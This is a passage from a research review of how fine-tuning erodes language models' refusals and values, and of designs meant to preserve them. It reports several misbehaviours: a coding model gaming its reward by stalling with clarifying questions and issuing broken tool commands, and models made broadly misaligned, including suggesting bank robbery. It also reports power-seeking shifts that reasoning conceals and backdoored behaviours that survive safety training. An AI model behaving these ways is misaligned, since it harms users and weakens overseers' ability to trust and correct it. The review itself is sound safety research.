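Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. If the new task had pushed directly on y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to time, and doubling the time would have multiplied the harm by only four.

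Springer and colleagues state the same result for a full-sized model. The result requires that the value depends on a few sharply curved directions, that the first training steps barely move the model along these directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path toward them. Under these conditions, the harm early in training grows with the fourth power of training time. This could explain why some models seem stable for several steps and then suddenly stop refusing.

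Springer and colleagues also conclude that existing defences, which remove the part of each update that points in a sensitive direction, protect a model only temporarily. The bending alone doesn't imply this, because in the two-weight model a developer who blocked every change to y would preserve refusals completely. The defence fails only if the sensitive directions rotate during training and the developer keeps blocking the old ones. The researchers expect such rotation but did not measure it.

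### How far the fourth-power law holds

The law assumes that the loss function is smooth and that training follows its slope in infinitely small steps, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the bending is present. Springer and colleagues say that trained values are inevitably lost, but they prove this only for models and tasks that meet all three conditions.

Even then, the proof has a gap. It leaves an error term that grows with the third power of training time, and over short times a third power is larger than a fourth. This could matter in the two-weight model if the floor of the valley curves, so that the harm is (y − 0.01x²)² instead of y². The curvature at the starting point and the path that training takes are the same as before, but the path now runs along the valley floor, and the harm at time 8 is less than 0.0001 instead of 0.41. The fourth-power law is therefore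 a plausible pattern for early training, but the theory doesn't rule out exceptions.

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets. An AI judge rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After training on 100 school maths problems, Qwen's average rose from 1.24 to 3.42, nearly as high as the 3.98 after training on openly harmful answers. Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. When they trained Llama with LoRA on the maths problems or on summaries of conversations, its score did not rise, which is evidence against the idea that harm is inevitable.

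Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets that moved the model further in those directions mostly did more damage. One dataset was an exception, and with LoRA there was no clear relationship. These results support the claim that movement in sensitive directions is harmful, but they don't show whether curvature moves the weights in those directions. Measuring the bending would have taken too much computation, and the researchers did not track the harm over time to see whether it followed a fourth power.

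### Refusals that survive inside the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined what changes inside a model when it stops refusing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. After this, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then trained all the weights on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Five passes through these examples took only 25 training steps.

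| Safety training before the 100 examples | Llama's harmful answers, before and after | Qwen's harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| 256 extra examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| About 10,000 extra examples | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

Results were similar with a second collection of ordinary instructions, and with models whose safety training used a different method, direct preference optimisation. A Llama model trained with that method went from 0 to 67 percent harmful answers after further training on 100 examples, and reached only 68 percent after 5,000. Nearly all of the loss of safety therefore happened within the first few dozen steps, so a test of the fourth-power law would have to measure those steps.

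Abilities declined less, though the loss was not trivial. Guo and colleagues had trained two models to answer science questions. After further training on the same 100 examples, Llama's accuracy fell from 91 to 77 percent and Qwen's from 96 to 91 percent.

Some earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. This did less harm to the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, but 54 percent of its answers were still harmful, compared with 83 percent after training on random examples.

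To see whether the model had forgotten how to refuse, they decoded its activations after each layer as if that layer were the last. This gives each layer one score for words that begin a refusal and another for words that begin a compliant answer. In the safe model, the refusal score is higher in the late layers. After training on the 100 examples, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends higher. The model still seems to represent the request as one that calls for a refusal, even though it complies.

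In a further test, called activation patching, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where it chooses its first word. Copying the activations after the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. A high figure is expected there, because the only remaining step is converting the activations into word probabilities. Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect. This result is more informative, because it shows that the fine-tuned model's late layers could still favour complying when given the safe model's earlier activations.

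Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, without further training. They fell from 86 to 35 percent in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 60 to 2 percent in the one with 10,000.

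Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge needed for refusing survived and that fine-tuning had only disrupted how it reached the output. The evidence is good but not conclusive. A model without safety training might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal, because ordinary text usually continues that way. Refusing is also easy to teach, so the ten examples may have taught it anew rather than revived an old disposition. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the same ten examples to a model that had never been trained to refuse. The repaired models may also have begun refusing harmless requests, which the tests of general knowledge and reading would not have detected.

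The repair also had to come from outside the model. The refusal signal was present throughout the harmless training but did not stop the compliance signal from overtaking it.

### Was the valley steep to begin with?

The two groups disagree about the starting point. Springer and colleagues theorize that a safe model sits in a valley that is steep in a few directions. Guo and colleagues also found that safety depends on few directions, but in their measurements, extra safety training made the valley about a hundred times flatter in most layers. After training on the 100 ordinary examples, the valley stayed flat or became flatter in most of the model and grew steeper only in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one. For science questions, the same measurement rose by a factor of only 1.2.

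If that is right, the theory's formula starts from the wrong value for the curvature. With a hundredth of the curvature, the same movement of the weights should do a hundredth of the harm, yet refusals collapsed within 25 steps. Springer and colleagues treat changes in curvature during training as a minor correction, but an eleven-fold increase is too large to treat that way.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Guo and colleagues measured steepness. They used the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrinks as refusals become more certain. For a single yes-or-no choice controlled by one weight, it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 90 to 99 percent lowers it a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Fine-tuning that made refusals less certain would then increase the measured steepness again, as a result of the damage rather than its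 cause. This wouldn't explain why the steepening appeared only in the last layers, so the location of the change is probably the more reliable finding.

In the theory, the curvature of the value determines how much harm a movement does, and the curvature of the new task's loss determines whether the path bends. Guo and colleagues measured only the curvature of the value, so neither group has tested the bending.

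### Values other than refusal

Most of this research concerns refusals because they are easy to count. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied broader values in *VISA*. They trained three models on material about maths, medicine or law, then collected 20 answers to each of 60 questions. GPT-4o compared every answer with a fixed reference answer and judged which was, for example, more secular, more individualist or more progressive about gender roles. The models' value profiles shifted, although the training material was meant to teach only facts and skills.

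They trained two Qwen3 models on 500 maths problems and measured drift on a scale where zero means no change. The drift score was 0.119 for the model with 0.6 billion weights and 0.077 for the one with 8 billion. The larger model's maths exam score rose from 52 to 58 percent. The original model's drift is zero by definition, so the results don't show how much an unchanged model would appear to drift if tested twice. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.077 is noise.

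Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test for drift and measured how much its results vary when the model hasn't changed. The test has 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or power than its task needs, 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. Each of the 60 questions comes in six wordings. Every model answered everything twice. On the questions about resources and power, a model's two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect on these questions was between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model.

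Kaplan then fine-tuned two models on 6,000 answers to medical questions. When all the answers were correct, the test detected no increase in the models' inclination to seek resources or power. But refusals of harmful requests fell by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5 9B when it answered without reasoning first. Harmless training therefore weakened one value and left another roughly unchanged, so an average over many values could miss the damage.

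In a second series, Kaplan replaced some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table shows how much less often Qwen declined extra resources or power, compared with the version trained only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen reasons before answering | Qwen answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
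| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

At 75 percent, a developer who tested the model with its reasoning switched on would have found nothing wrong. About 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid four fifths of the shift. The reasoning looked about as well aligned as the answers, so the model wasn't planning one thing and saying another. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, which favours the first explanation, though that result was less certain.

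### Erased, overridden or scored differently

A lower score on a test of values can come from quite different changes in the model, and they call for different remedies.

| What happened | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Training erased the value | The model needs as many examples to relearn it as a model that never had it |
| Something overrides the value at the output | Internal signals of the value remain, and a prompt or a few examples bring the behaviour back |
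| Only the score changed | The difference disappears when researchers repeat the test or change how they score it |

The refusals that Guo and colleagues studied fit the middle row best, though this is tentative without a comparison with a model that never had safety training. Kaplan's results with Qwen are almost the reverse, because the disposition behind direct answers had changed but reasoning masked the change.

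Kaplan also tracked Qwen's activations along a direction associated with seeking power. Training on correct medical advice shifted them about twice as far as the further shift that harmful advice then added, yet the model trained on correct advice was no more inclined to seek resources or power. Activations can therefore shift a long way without a matching change in behaviour, so researchers need to compare the shift with one from equally long training on harmless data before they can call it drift.

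Scoring can change the conclusion just as easily. In Guo and colleagues' main test, the released models resisted about 93 percent of harmful requests. In another published test, the released model resisted only 45 percent. Training on 10,000 extra safety examples raised that to 90 percent, and training on 100 ordinary examples then lowered it to 47 percent. By this measure, the ordinary examples only undid the extra safety training, whereas by the main test they left the models far less safe than at release.

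Detecting small differences between models takes a lot of data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and answers to rewordings of the same question aren't independent. Some published studies of drift use as few as eight questions.

### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

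All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. Reinforcement learning seems to disturb old abilities less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods in language models and robot controllers. Among models that had learned a new task about equally well, it found that those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

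They could predict how much a model forgot from the KL divergence between its new and old answers on the new task. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. One version is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in plain prose 40 percent of the time, correctly in formal notation 10 percent of the time, and wrongly the other half of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both kinds of correct answer, so it can arrive at 80 percent prose and 20 percent notation, which preserves the old ratio and gives a KL divergence of 0.69. Supervised training on examples written in notation pushes the model toward always using notation, which gives a KL divergence of 2.30. Both models now always answer correctly, but the supervised one has moved much further from its old answers. Reinforcement learning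 tends toward the nearer solution because it learns from answers the model already gives.

This preference for small changes can protect goals only partly. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change on the new task, but under the assumptions of Springer and colleagues, the loss of a value equals the KL divergence on the prompts where that value matters. A model could stay close to its old answers on maths while moving far from them on requests for poison. The preference also doesn't help if the reward conflicts with the value. When users reward a programming assistant for complying, the smallest change that earns the reward still makes it more compliant.

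On tasks that are new to the model, the nearest solution may also be far away. The reasoning text that some advanced models write before an answer has become hard for people to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that if the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no limit on how far a model's reasoning text can drift from human language. Supervised training does limit the drift, because it keeps pulling the model toward a fixed body of text.

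They trained three small models on school maths problems and had other models try to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. Llama and Gemma, which could solve almost none of the problems beforehand, produced reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. There was hardly any difference for Qwen, which already answered correctly about 60 percent of the time. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues, since Qwen needed to change little to earn the reward.

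Sullivan and Koller did not measure values, but a value that doesn't affect the reward is similar to the reasoning text in that nothing in the training pulls it back if it moves. For Llama and Gemma, separate runs on the same problems also produced reasoning that was harder for the models from other runs to follow, so the direction of the drift depended partly on chance. Such drift is closer to random noise than to a steady push, and a weak restoring force might be enough to contain it. Supervised training, by contrast, limits how far the model can drift but pulls it steadily toward the training examples, including any bad habits in them.

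### Drift in products that keep learning

No report published in 2026 appears to have measured how broad values such as honesty change in a product that developers keep retraining on its users' behaviour. Some studies have compared commercial chatbots at different dates. In one, cited by Kaplan, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But a provider can replace the model behind a name, so the result doesn't show whether further training caused the change.

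The closest case involves a narrower disposition. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning on what users do with its edits. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward ever made asking more questions a disadvantage, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* summarises another case, in which the model learned to issue broken tool commands to avoid a negative reward.

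Under steady training pressure, Composer drifted toward making fewer edits, and neither the model nor its training reversed the drift. Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. They could do this because the rate was easy to measure and they knew roughly what it should be. They would have no such convenient measure for a slow loss of honesty.

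## Whether trained values return after a disturbance

Although nothing in Composer's training reversed its drift, language models might still have a restoring force that nobody designed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that they do, but that it pulls a model away from its trained values. In their theory, a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity.

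### Why the larger dataset might win

In this argument, a language model is a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability of one half, an efficient code can store that word in one bit. A word with a probability of one eighth takes three bits. So training that makes a text more probable also shortens its compressed version.

A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly. Suppose it has learned from a million pre-training documents and a thousand examples of good behaviour. Saving one bit on every document saves as much in total as saving a thousand bits on every example, so when the model must also fit new data, it loses the least compression overall by fitting the examples less well. Ji and colleagues derive a law from this, in which adding a small third dataset worsens the fit to the other two in inverse proportion to their sizes. Here,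 the fit to the examples would deteriorate about a thousand times faster than the fit to the documents. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring further.

However, the law doesn't establish a restoring force. The fit to both datasets gets worse, so the model also moves away from pre-training, though more slowly. The proof also assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, but developers usually stop using the pre-training text before they fine-tune, so the loss no longer includes it.

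To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, saved each one at three points, and trained each saved version on answers from the others. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. On Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, Llama 2 7B had a loss of 0.16 going from the second version back to the first and 0.20 going forward. On safety data the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The earlier versions' answers may also have been more predictable, which would lower the loss even if the model had to change just as much.

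In a second set of experiments, Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe. Their scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. If this result holds, greater size makes a reversal easier, even though it helps models tolerate random noise in their weights.

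The unsafe conversations were themselves a push away from safety, though, so these experiments can't show that a model would go back without one.

### What the rebound pulls towards

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained some models to be safe and then unsafe, and others to misbehave and then behave well. Both groups quickly rebounded to their starting level, however long the first round of training had lasted, so good and bad dispositions were both unstable.

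Their explanation depends on how a training step works. Each step raises the probability of the words in the training example and lowers the probability of the words the model expected instead. If a model nearly always refuses, even unrelated training can push down the words it uses to refuse. Let S be the probability of a good answer. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force on S is

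(1 − S)B − SG,

where G and B measure how narrow the model's good and bad answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible words. It is 1 if the model always uses the same word, and 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4, if it chooses equally among four.

The force is zero when S equals B/(G + B). If the good and bad answers are equally varied, this value is one half. If the model refuses with one fixed word but complies with any of four, it is 0.2. Pre-training doesn't appear in this expression. In this simplified case, unrelated training would pull the model towards a balance between its good and bad answers, wherever it started.

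The formula also predicts that narrow safety training wears off faster. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single template to many styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower sets lost it faster, whether they were next trained on unsafe answers or on Alpaca. Measuring the forces directly would be impractical in models of this size, so the experiments support only the general pattern.

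Some training examples may cause more of this reversal than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* ranked 15,000 harmless examples by the size of their gradients, which indicates how strongly each would change the model. Qwen 2.5 7B originally complied with 2.1 percent of harmful requests. That rose to 18.4 percent after training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, compared with 5.8 percent after training on 3,000 from the middle of the ranking.

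The high-gradient examples also left the model's answers closer to its pre-trained version's, with a KL divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18. The same happened in Llama 3.1 8B, but that model remained much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pre-trained one (0.51), so it had reverted only slightly.

These examples were mostly questions with very short answers, whereas the aligned models tended to write long ones. Learning to answer briefly could have disturbed the refusals without any pull towards pre-training. A more direct test compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones. Larger gradients pointed slightly more in that direction, but only in parts of the last layer, where the correlations were 0.18 to 0.41.

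### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also move a model to a state that neither its developers nor the new examples specified. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a different model. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 percent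 of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time.

A model can give bad advice about cars without recommending robbery, yet training on bad advice often causes broader misalignment. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Two other findings suggest that broad misalignment is also more stable while the bad training continues. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, so developers can avoid the spread by stopping early. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions that training might reach. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the bad data equally well but stayed better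 aligned elsewhere.

A narrow solution therefore seems to exist, but further training moves the model away from it. Stopping early works for a single round of fine-tuning, but a system that keeps learning while in use has no such stopping point, so a bad habit learned from its users would have time to spread.

The broad solution may be easy to learn because the model already contains the necessary parts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal directions before any misaligned model existed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. By this account, training on bad advice makes a villainous persona more probable, and the model then shows that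 persona's other habits too.

### Recovery with good data

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned, even though the insecure training had been on code. The recovery took far less data than the original training, as it does when refusals return after a few safety examples.

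The recovery was less complete than those scores suggest. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code that caused it.

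Training on correct health advice probably pushed the model back to its earlier behaviour, rather than leaving it to return on its own. The advice doesn't mention code or crime, but it is what a helpful assistant would give, so training on it favours that persona, just as training on bad advice favours a villain. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports this interpretation. It describes features that weaken in misaligned models, and finds that reactivating some of them can realign the model.

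Even the speed of recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again, so the first experiment wasn't good evidence that recovery had made the model's values harder to dislodge. They tested one model on eight questions, which isn't enough to refute the result with GPT-4o, but their finding makes such comparisons hard to trust unless the good and bad answers have similar lengths.

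A model can also keep a trace of earlier training that is no longer visible in its test scores. Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave, used good data to bring their scores back to the starting level, and then repeated the bad training. Models that had received more bad training in the first round relapsed faster. Safety training left a similar trace, which suggests that later training had overridden the safety training without completely erasing it. The trace sped up relearning when the model was trained on similar data again, but there is no sign that it restored the earlier behavior without such training.

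### A switch or a gradual change

Li and colleagues found that models trained on bad data misbehaved less on prompts further from that data. A model that had flipped from a good persona to an evil one should misbehave on all sorts of questions. For 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts, then trained the model on the bad data and scored its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. When they used instructions to make models evil, distance made no difference.

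That correlation probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is for any single prompt, because it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the layer with the best fit. But other results also count against a single evil state. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. In one model, the internal directions for misalignment learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04.

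The evidence for a switch comes mainly from steering. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62 percent of its answers became misaligned, and they could bring misaligned models almost back to normal in the same way. Wang and colleagues found one "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. These results show that a few internal features strongly influence behavior, but behavior could still change gradually as those features strengthen.

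Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health examples or 75 percent of the coding examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. As with refusals, the change may have been gradual and only looked like a threshold because of how it was scored.

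The change therefore looks more gradual than switch-like, at least in these models. Researchers could test this by training a well-behaved copy and a misaligned copy of a model for a long time on the same mix of good and bad advice. If the copies remained different, each would be in its own basin.

### Values placed in pre-training

If models return to what they learned in pre-training, developers could instill good values at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent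 for the model trained with them. On topics the documents had not covered, the figures were 40 and 6 percent.

The advantage remained after both models went through the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time, while the other model's rate was still 9 percent.

Elasticity doesn't explain all the results. Adding about a tenth as many documents, and only in the last 1 percent of the model's initial training, worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After fine-tuning, the model chose badly 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the documents were present throughout. Another model was pre-trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. If fine-tuned models were pulled back toward their pre-training, this one should have been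 worse than the ordinary model after fine-tuning, but it was better.

Adding safety material earlier in pre-training isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights and added safety material from the start, after 20 percent of pre-training, after 60 percent, or never. The material included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. After fine-tuning on school maths, the models that had received it from the 20 percent point were among the safest, despite having seen less of it than those that received it from the start. Before any fine-tuning, the least safe models were those trained only on safe text, without this material.

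**These values gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning on bad advice.** When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models became broadly misaligned, and the extra documents made no consistent difference. Hidden behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model can also survive later safety training, so persistence isn't unique to good values.

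### Recovery without correction

To show that training itself restores values, researchers would have to disturb a value, continue training on neutral data, and check whether the value returned. Tice and colleagues did the last part of this test by training their finished models further on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' behaviour mostly stayed where fine-tuning had left it, whereas strong elasticity should have moved it back towards where it was at the end of pre-training.

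When Huang and colleagues used Alpaca data, which is also unrelated to safety, their models instead gradually lost the safe behaviour they had just learned. The two studies used different models and tests, but their supposedly neutral data also came from different sources.

| Study | State before the last stage | Data in the last stage | Where the model had seen such data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
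| Huang and colleagues | Newly trained to be safe | Alpaca | Before the safety training | Safety declined |
| Tice and colleagues | Finished model | Multiple-choice questions and Python | Partly in pre-training, and in fine-tuning | Little change |

Huang and colleagues trained their models on Alpaca before teaching them to be safe, so training on Alpaca again may have pulled the models back to that earlier stage. Tice and colleagues took some of their data from the mixture used to train the finished models, which may have kept those models from changing. In both cases, the "neutral" data may have favoured the state each model ended up in.

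Of these experiments, the one with Alpaca comes closest to the full test. If we count the safety training as the disturbance, the model moved back towards its earlier state without any examples of unsafe behaviour. But in doing so it lost the trained value and returned to its behaviour from before the safety training. A test of whether values recover would start with a model that already had a firm value, such as honesty, and weaken it with bad examples. It would then train both the weakened model and an undamaged copy on the same material, which would be new to them and unrelated to honesty. If honesty rose only in the weakened model, something other than corrective data would be restoring it.

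## Models built with discrete stores or fixed anchors

If ordinary training doesn't restore a weakened value, developers could build protection into the model. Some designs store what a model learns in separate slots, so that new training changes only a few of them. Others pull the model back towards a fixed copy of itself. Researchers built most of these designs to help models keep facts and skills, and have tested only some of them on values.

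### Snapping to the nearest entry

A discrete bottleneck is a layer that replaces an activation with the nearest entry in a list, called a codebook. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, gave each entry two parts, a key for finding it and a value for the model to use. Their model classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. An encoder, a network trained earlier whose weights stay frozen, turns the photograph into a list of numbers.
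2. Fixed random projections turn that list into several shorter ones, each with its own codebook.
3. In each codebook, the model finds the key closest to the short list.
4. It fetches the value paired with that key.
5. It averages the fetched values and converts the result into a probability for each possible answer.

The keys are frozen before the main training begins. From then on, each example changes only the values it fetches.

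Suppose a codebook has keys at 1, 2 and 3, and the value stored at each key is a probability of refusing a request. A request for poison has the encoding 2.2, so the model fetches the value at the nearest key, 2, which is 95 percent. If noise shifts the encoding to 2.4, the model still fetches that value. Training on a cookery request with the encoding 3.1 changes only the value at key 3. But if users reward compliance with requests encoded near 2, and each such training example lowers the value at key 2 by a tenth of its current level, ten examples reduce it from 95 to 33 percent. The model rounds activations to the nearest key, but the stored values are ordinary continuous weights, and nothing rounds them back after training changes them.

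Träuble and colleagues tested the design on photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained the model on two kinds at a time, going through each pair 2,000 times before moving on. Simple classifiers attached to the same encoders forgot much of what they had learned. With the bottleneck, the model was about as accurate as if it had been trained on all ten kinds together. With one encoder it reached 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for the only other method they knew of that suited the test.

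In exchange, the model was slightly less accurate than a simple classifier trained on all the data at once. The protection also weakened when each codebook had 256 or fewer entries, probably because different kinds of object then shared keys. The frozen encoder would be a more serious drawback for protecting a goal. It would prevent representation drift in the part of the model that recognises people, for example, but it would also prevent the model from learning that it had recognised them too narrowly.

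*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) adapts the bottleneck to encoder-only models, which process text but don't write it. The part that turns fetched values into an answer can have its own trainable weights, so later training could change what the model does with a value even if the value stayed the same.

*Codebook Features* (2023) applies codebooks to transformers, the networks behind chatbots. It replaces the output of a layer's components with a combination of a few codebook entries, then adds the result to the model's running total of activations. The total isn't restricted to codebook entries. The method was designed to make networks easier to understand and control, so it doesn't test whether anything survives later training. The model learns the entries, so further training could move them unless developers froze them.

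### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested separate storage in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, and the model reads only about a hundred of them for each token. To teach the model something new, they updated only the slots specific to that material and froze everything else.

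Memory slots are chosen for training with a score that search engines apply to words. It multiplies a slot's share of the current memory lookups by the logarithm of its rarity in ordinary text. Suppose slot A accounts for 5 percent of the lookups for a new fact but appears in 900 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, probably because it helps with something general, such as grammar. Slot B accounts for only 1 percent of the lookups and appears in four of the batches. A scores about 0.005 and B about 0.053, so training changes B first.

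The model learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA, and 11 percent with the sparse method, which learned the new facts equally well. The sparse method used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) than the other two, but it still forgot less when all three used the same one.

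The protection came from choosing which slots to leave unchanged. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the model consulted, it forgot more, and when they updated all the model's weights, it forgot far more. The choice of slots depends on the text used for comparison. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary web text, so slots that support refusals might look specific to a lesson about poison and be among the first to change. Developers could add harmful requests and refusals to the comparison text, but Lin and colleagues tested the method only on facts.

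A broad value such as honesty may also be harder to isolate than a fact, because it affects answers on almost every subject. A typical fact in the experiments involved 100 to 500 slots, and updating as few as 25 was sometimes enough for the model to answer a question about it.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and tries a second way of choosing slots, based on KL divergence. This improved retention when the new data gave a weak signal, but the balance between retaining old knowledge and learning new material varied by task. These tests also covered facts and reasoning, not values.

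### Layers that clean up activations

A codebook rounds an activation in one step, while an attractor layer does it through repeated updates, like a Hopfield network. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes a stable attractor as "naturally self-correcting" and suggests that attractor layers could keep a network's representation of an object steady.

*State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) adds an attractor layer to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its internal state from each step to the next. The attractor layer cleans up the state before the network combines it with the next item. The network trains on two losses, one for performance on the task and one for how well the attractor layer recovers a state corrupted by noise.

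The attractor layer pulls activations back, but it doesn't fix where they return to. During training, the network's current states are recomputed and the layer is trained to restore them. If later training moved those states, the attractors would follow, much as reactivation in the brain simulations strengthened whatever the network held at the time. Freezing the layer would keep the old attractors in place, but the layer would then pull useful new states back to the nearest old attractor. The design was meant to improve generalisation on sequences, not to test values.

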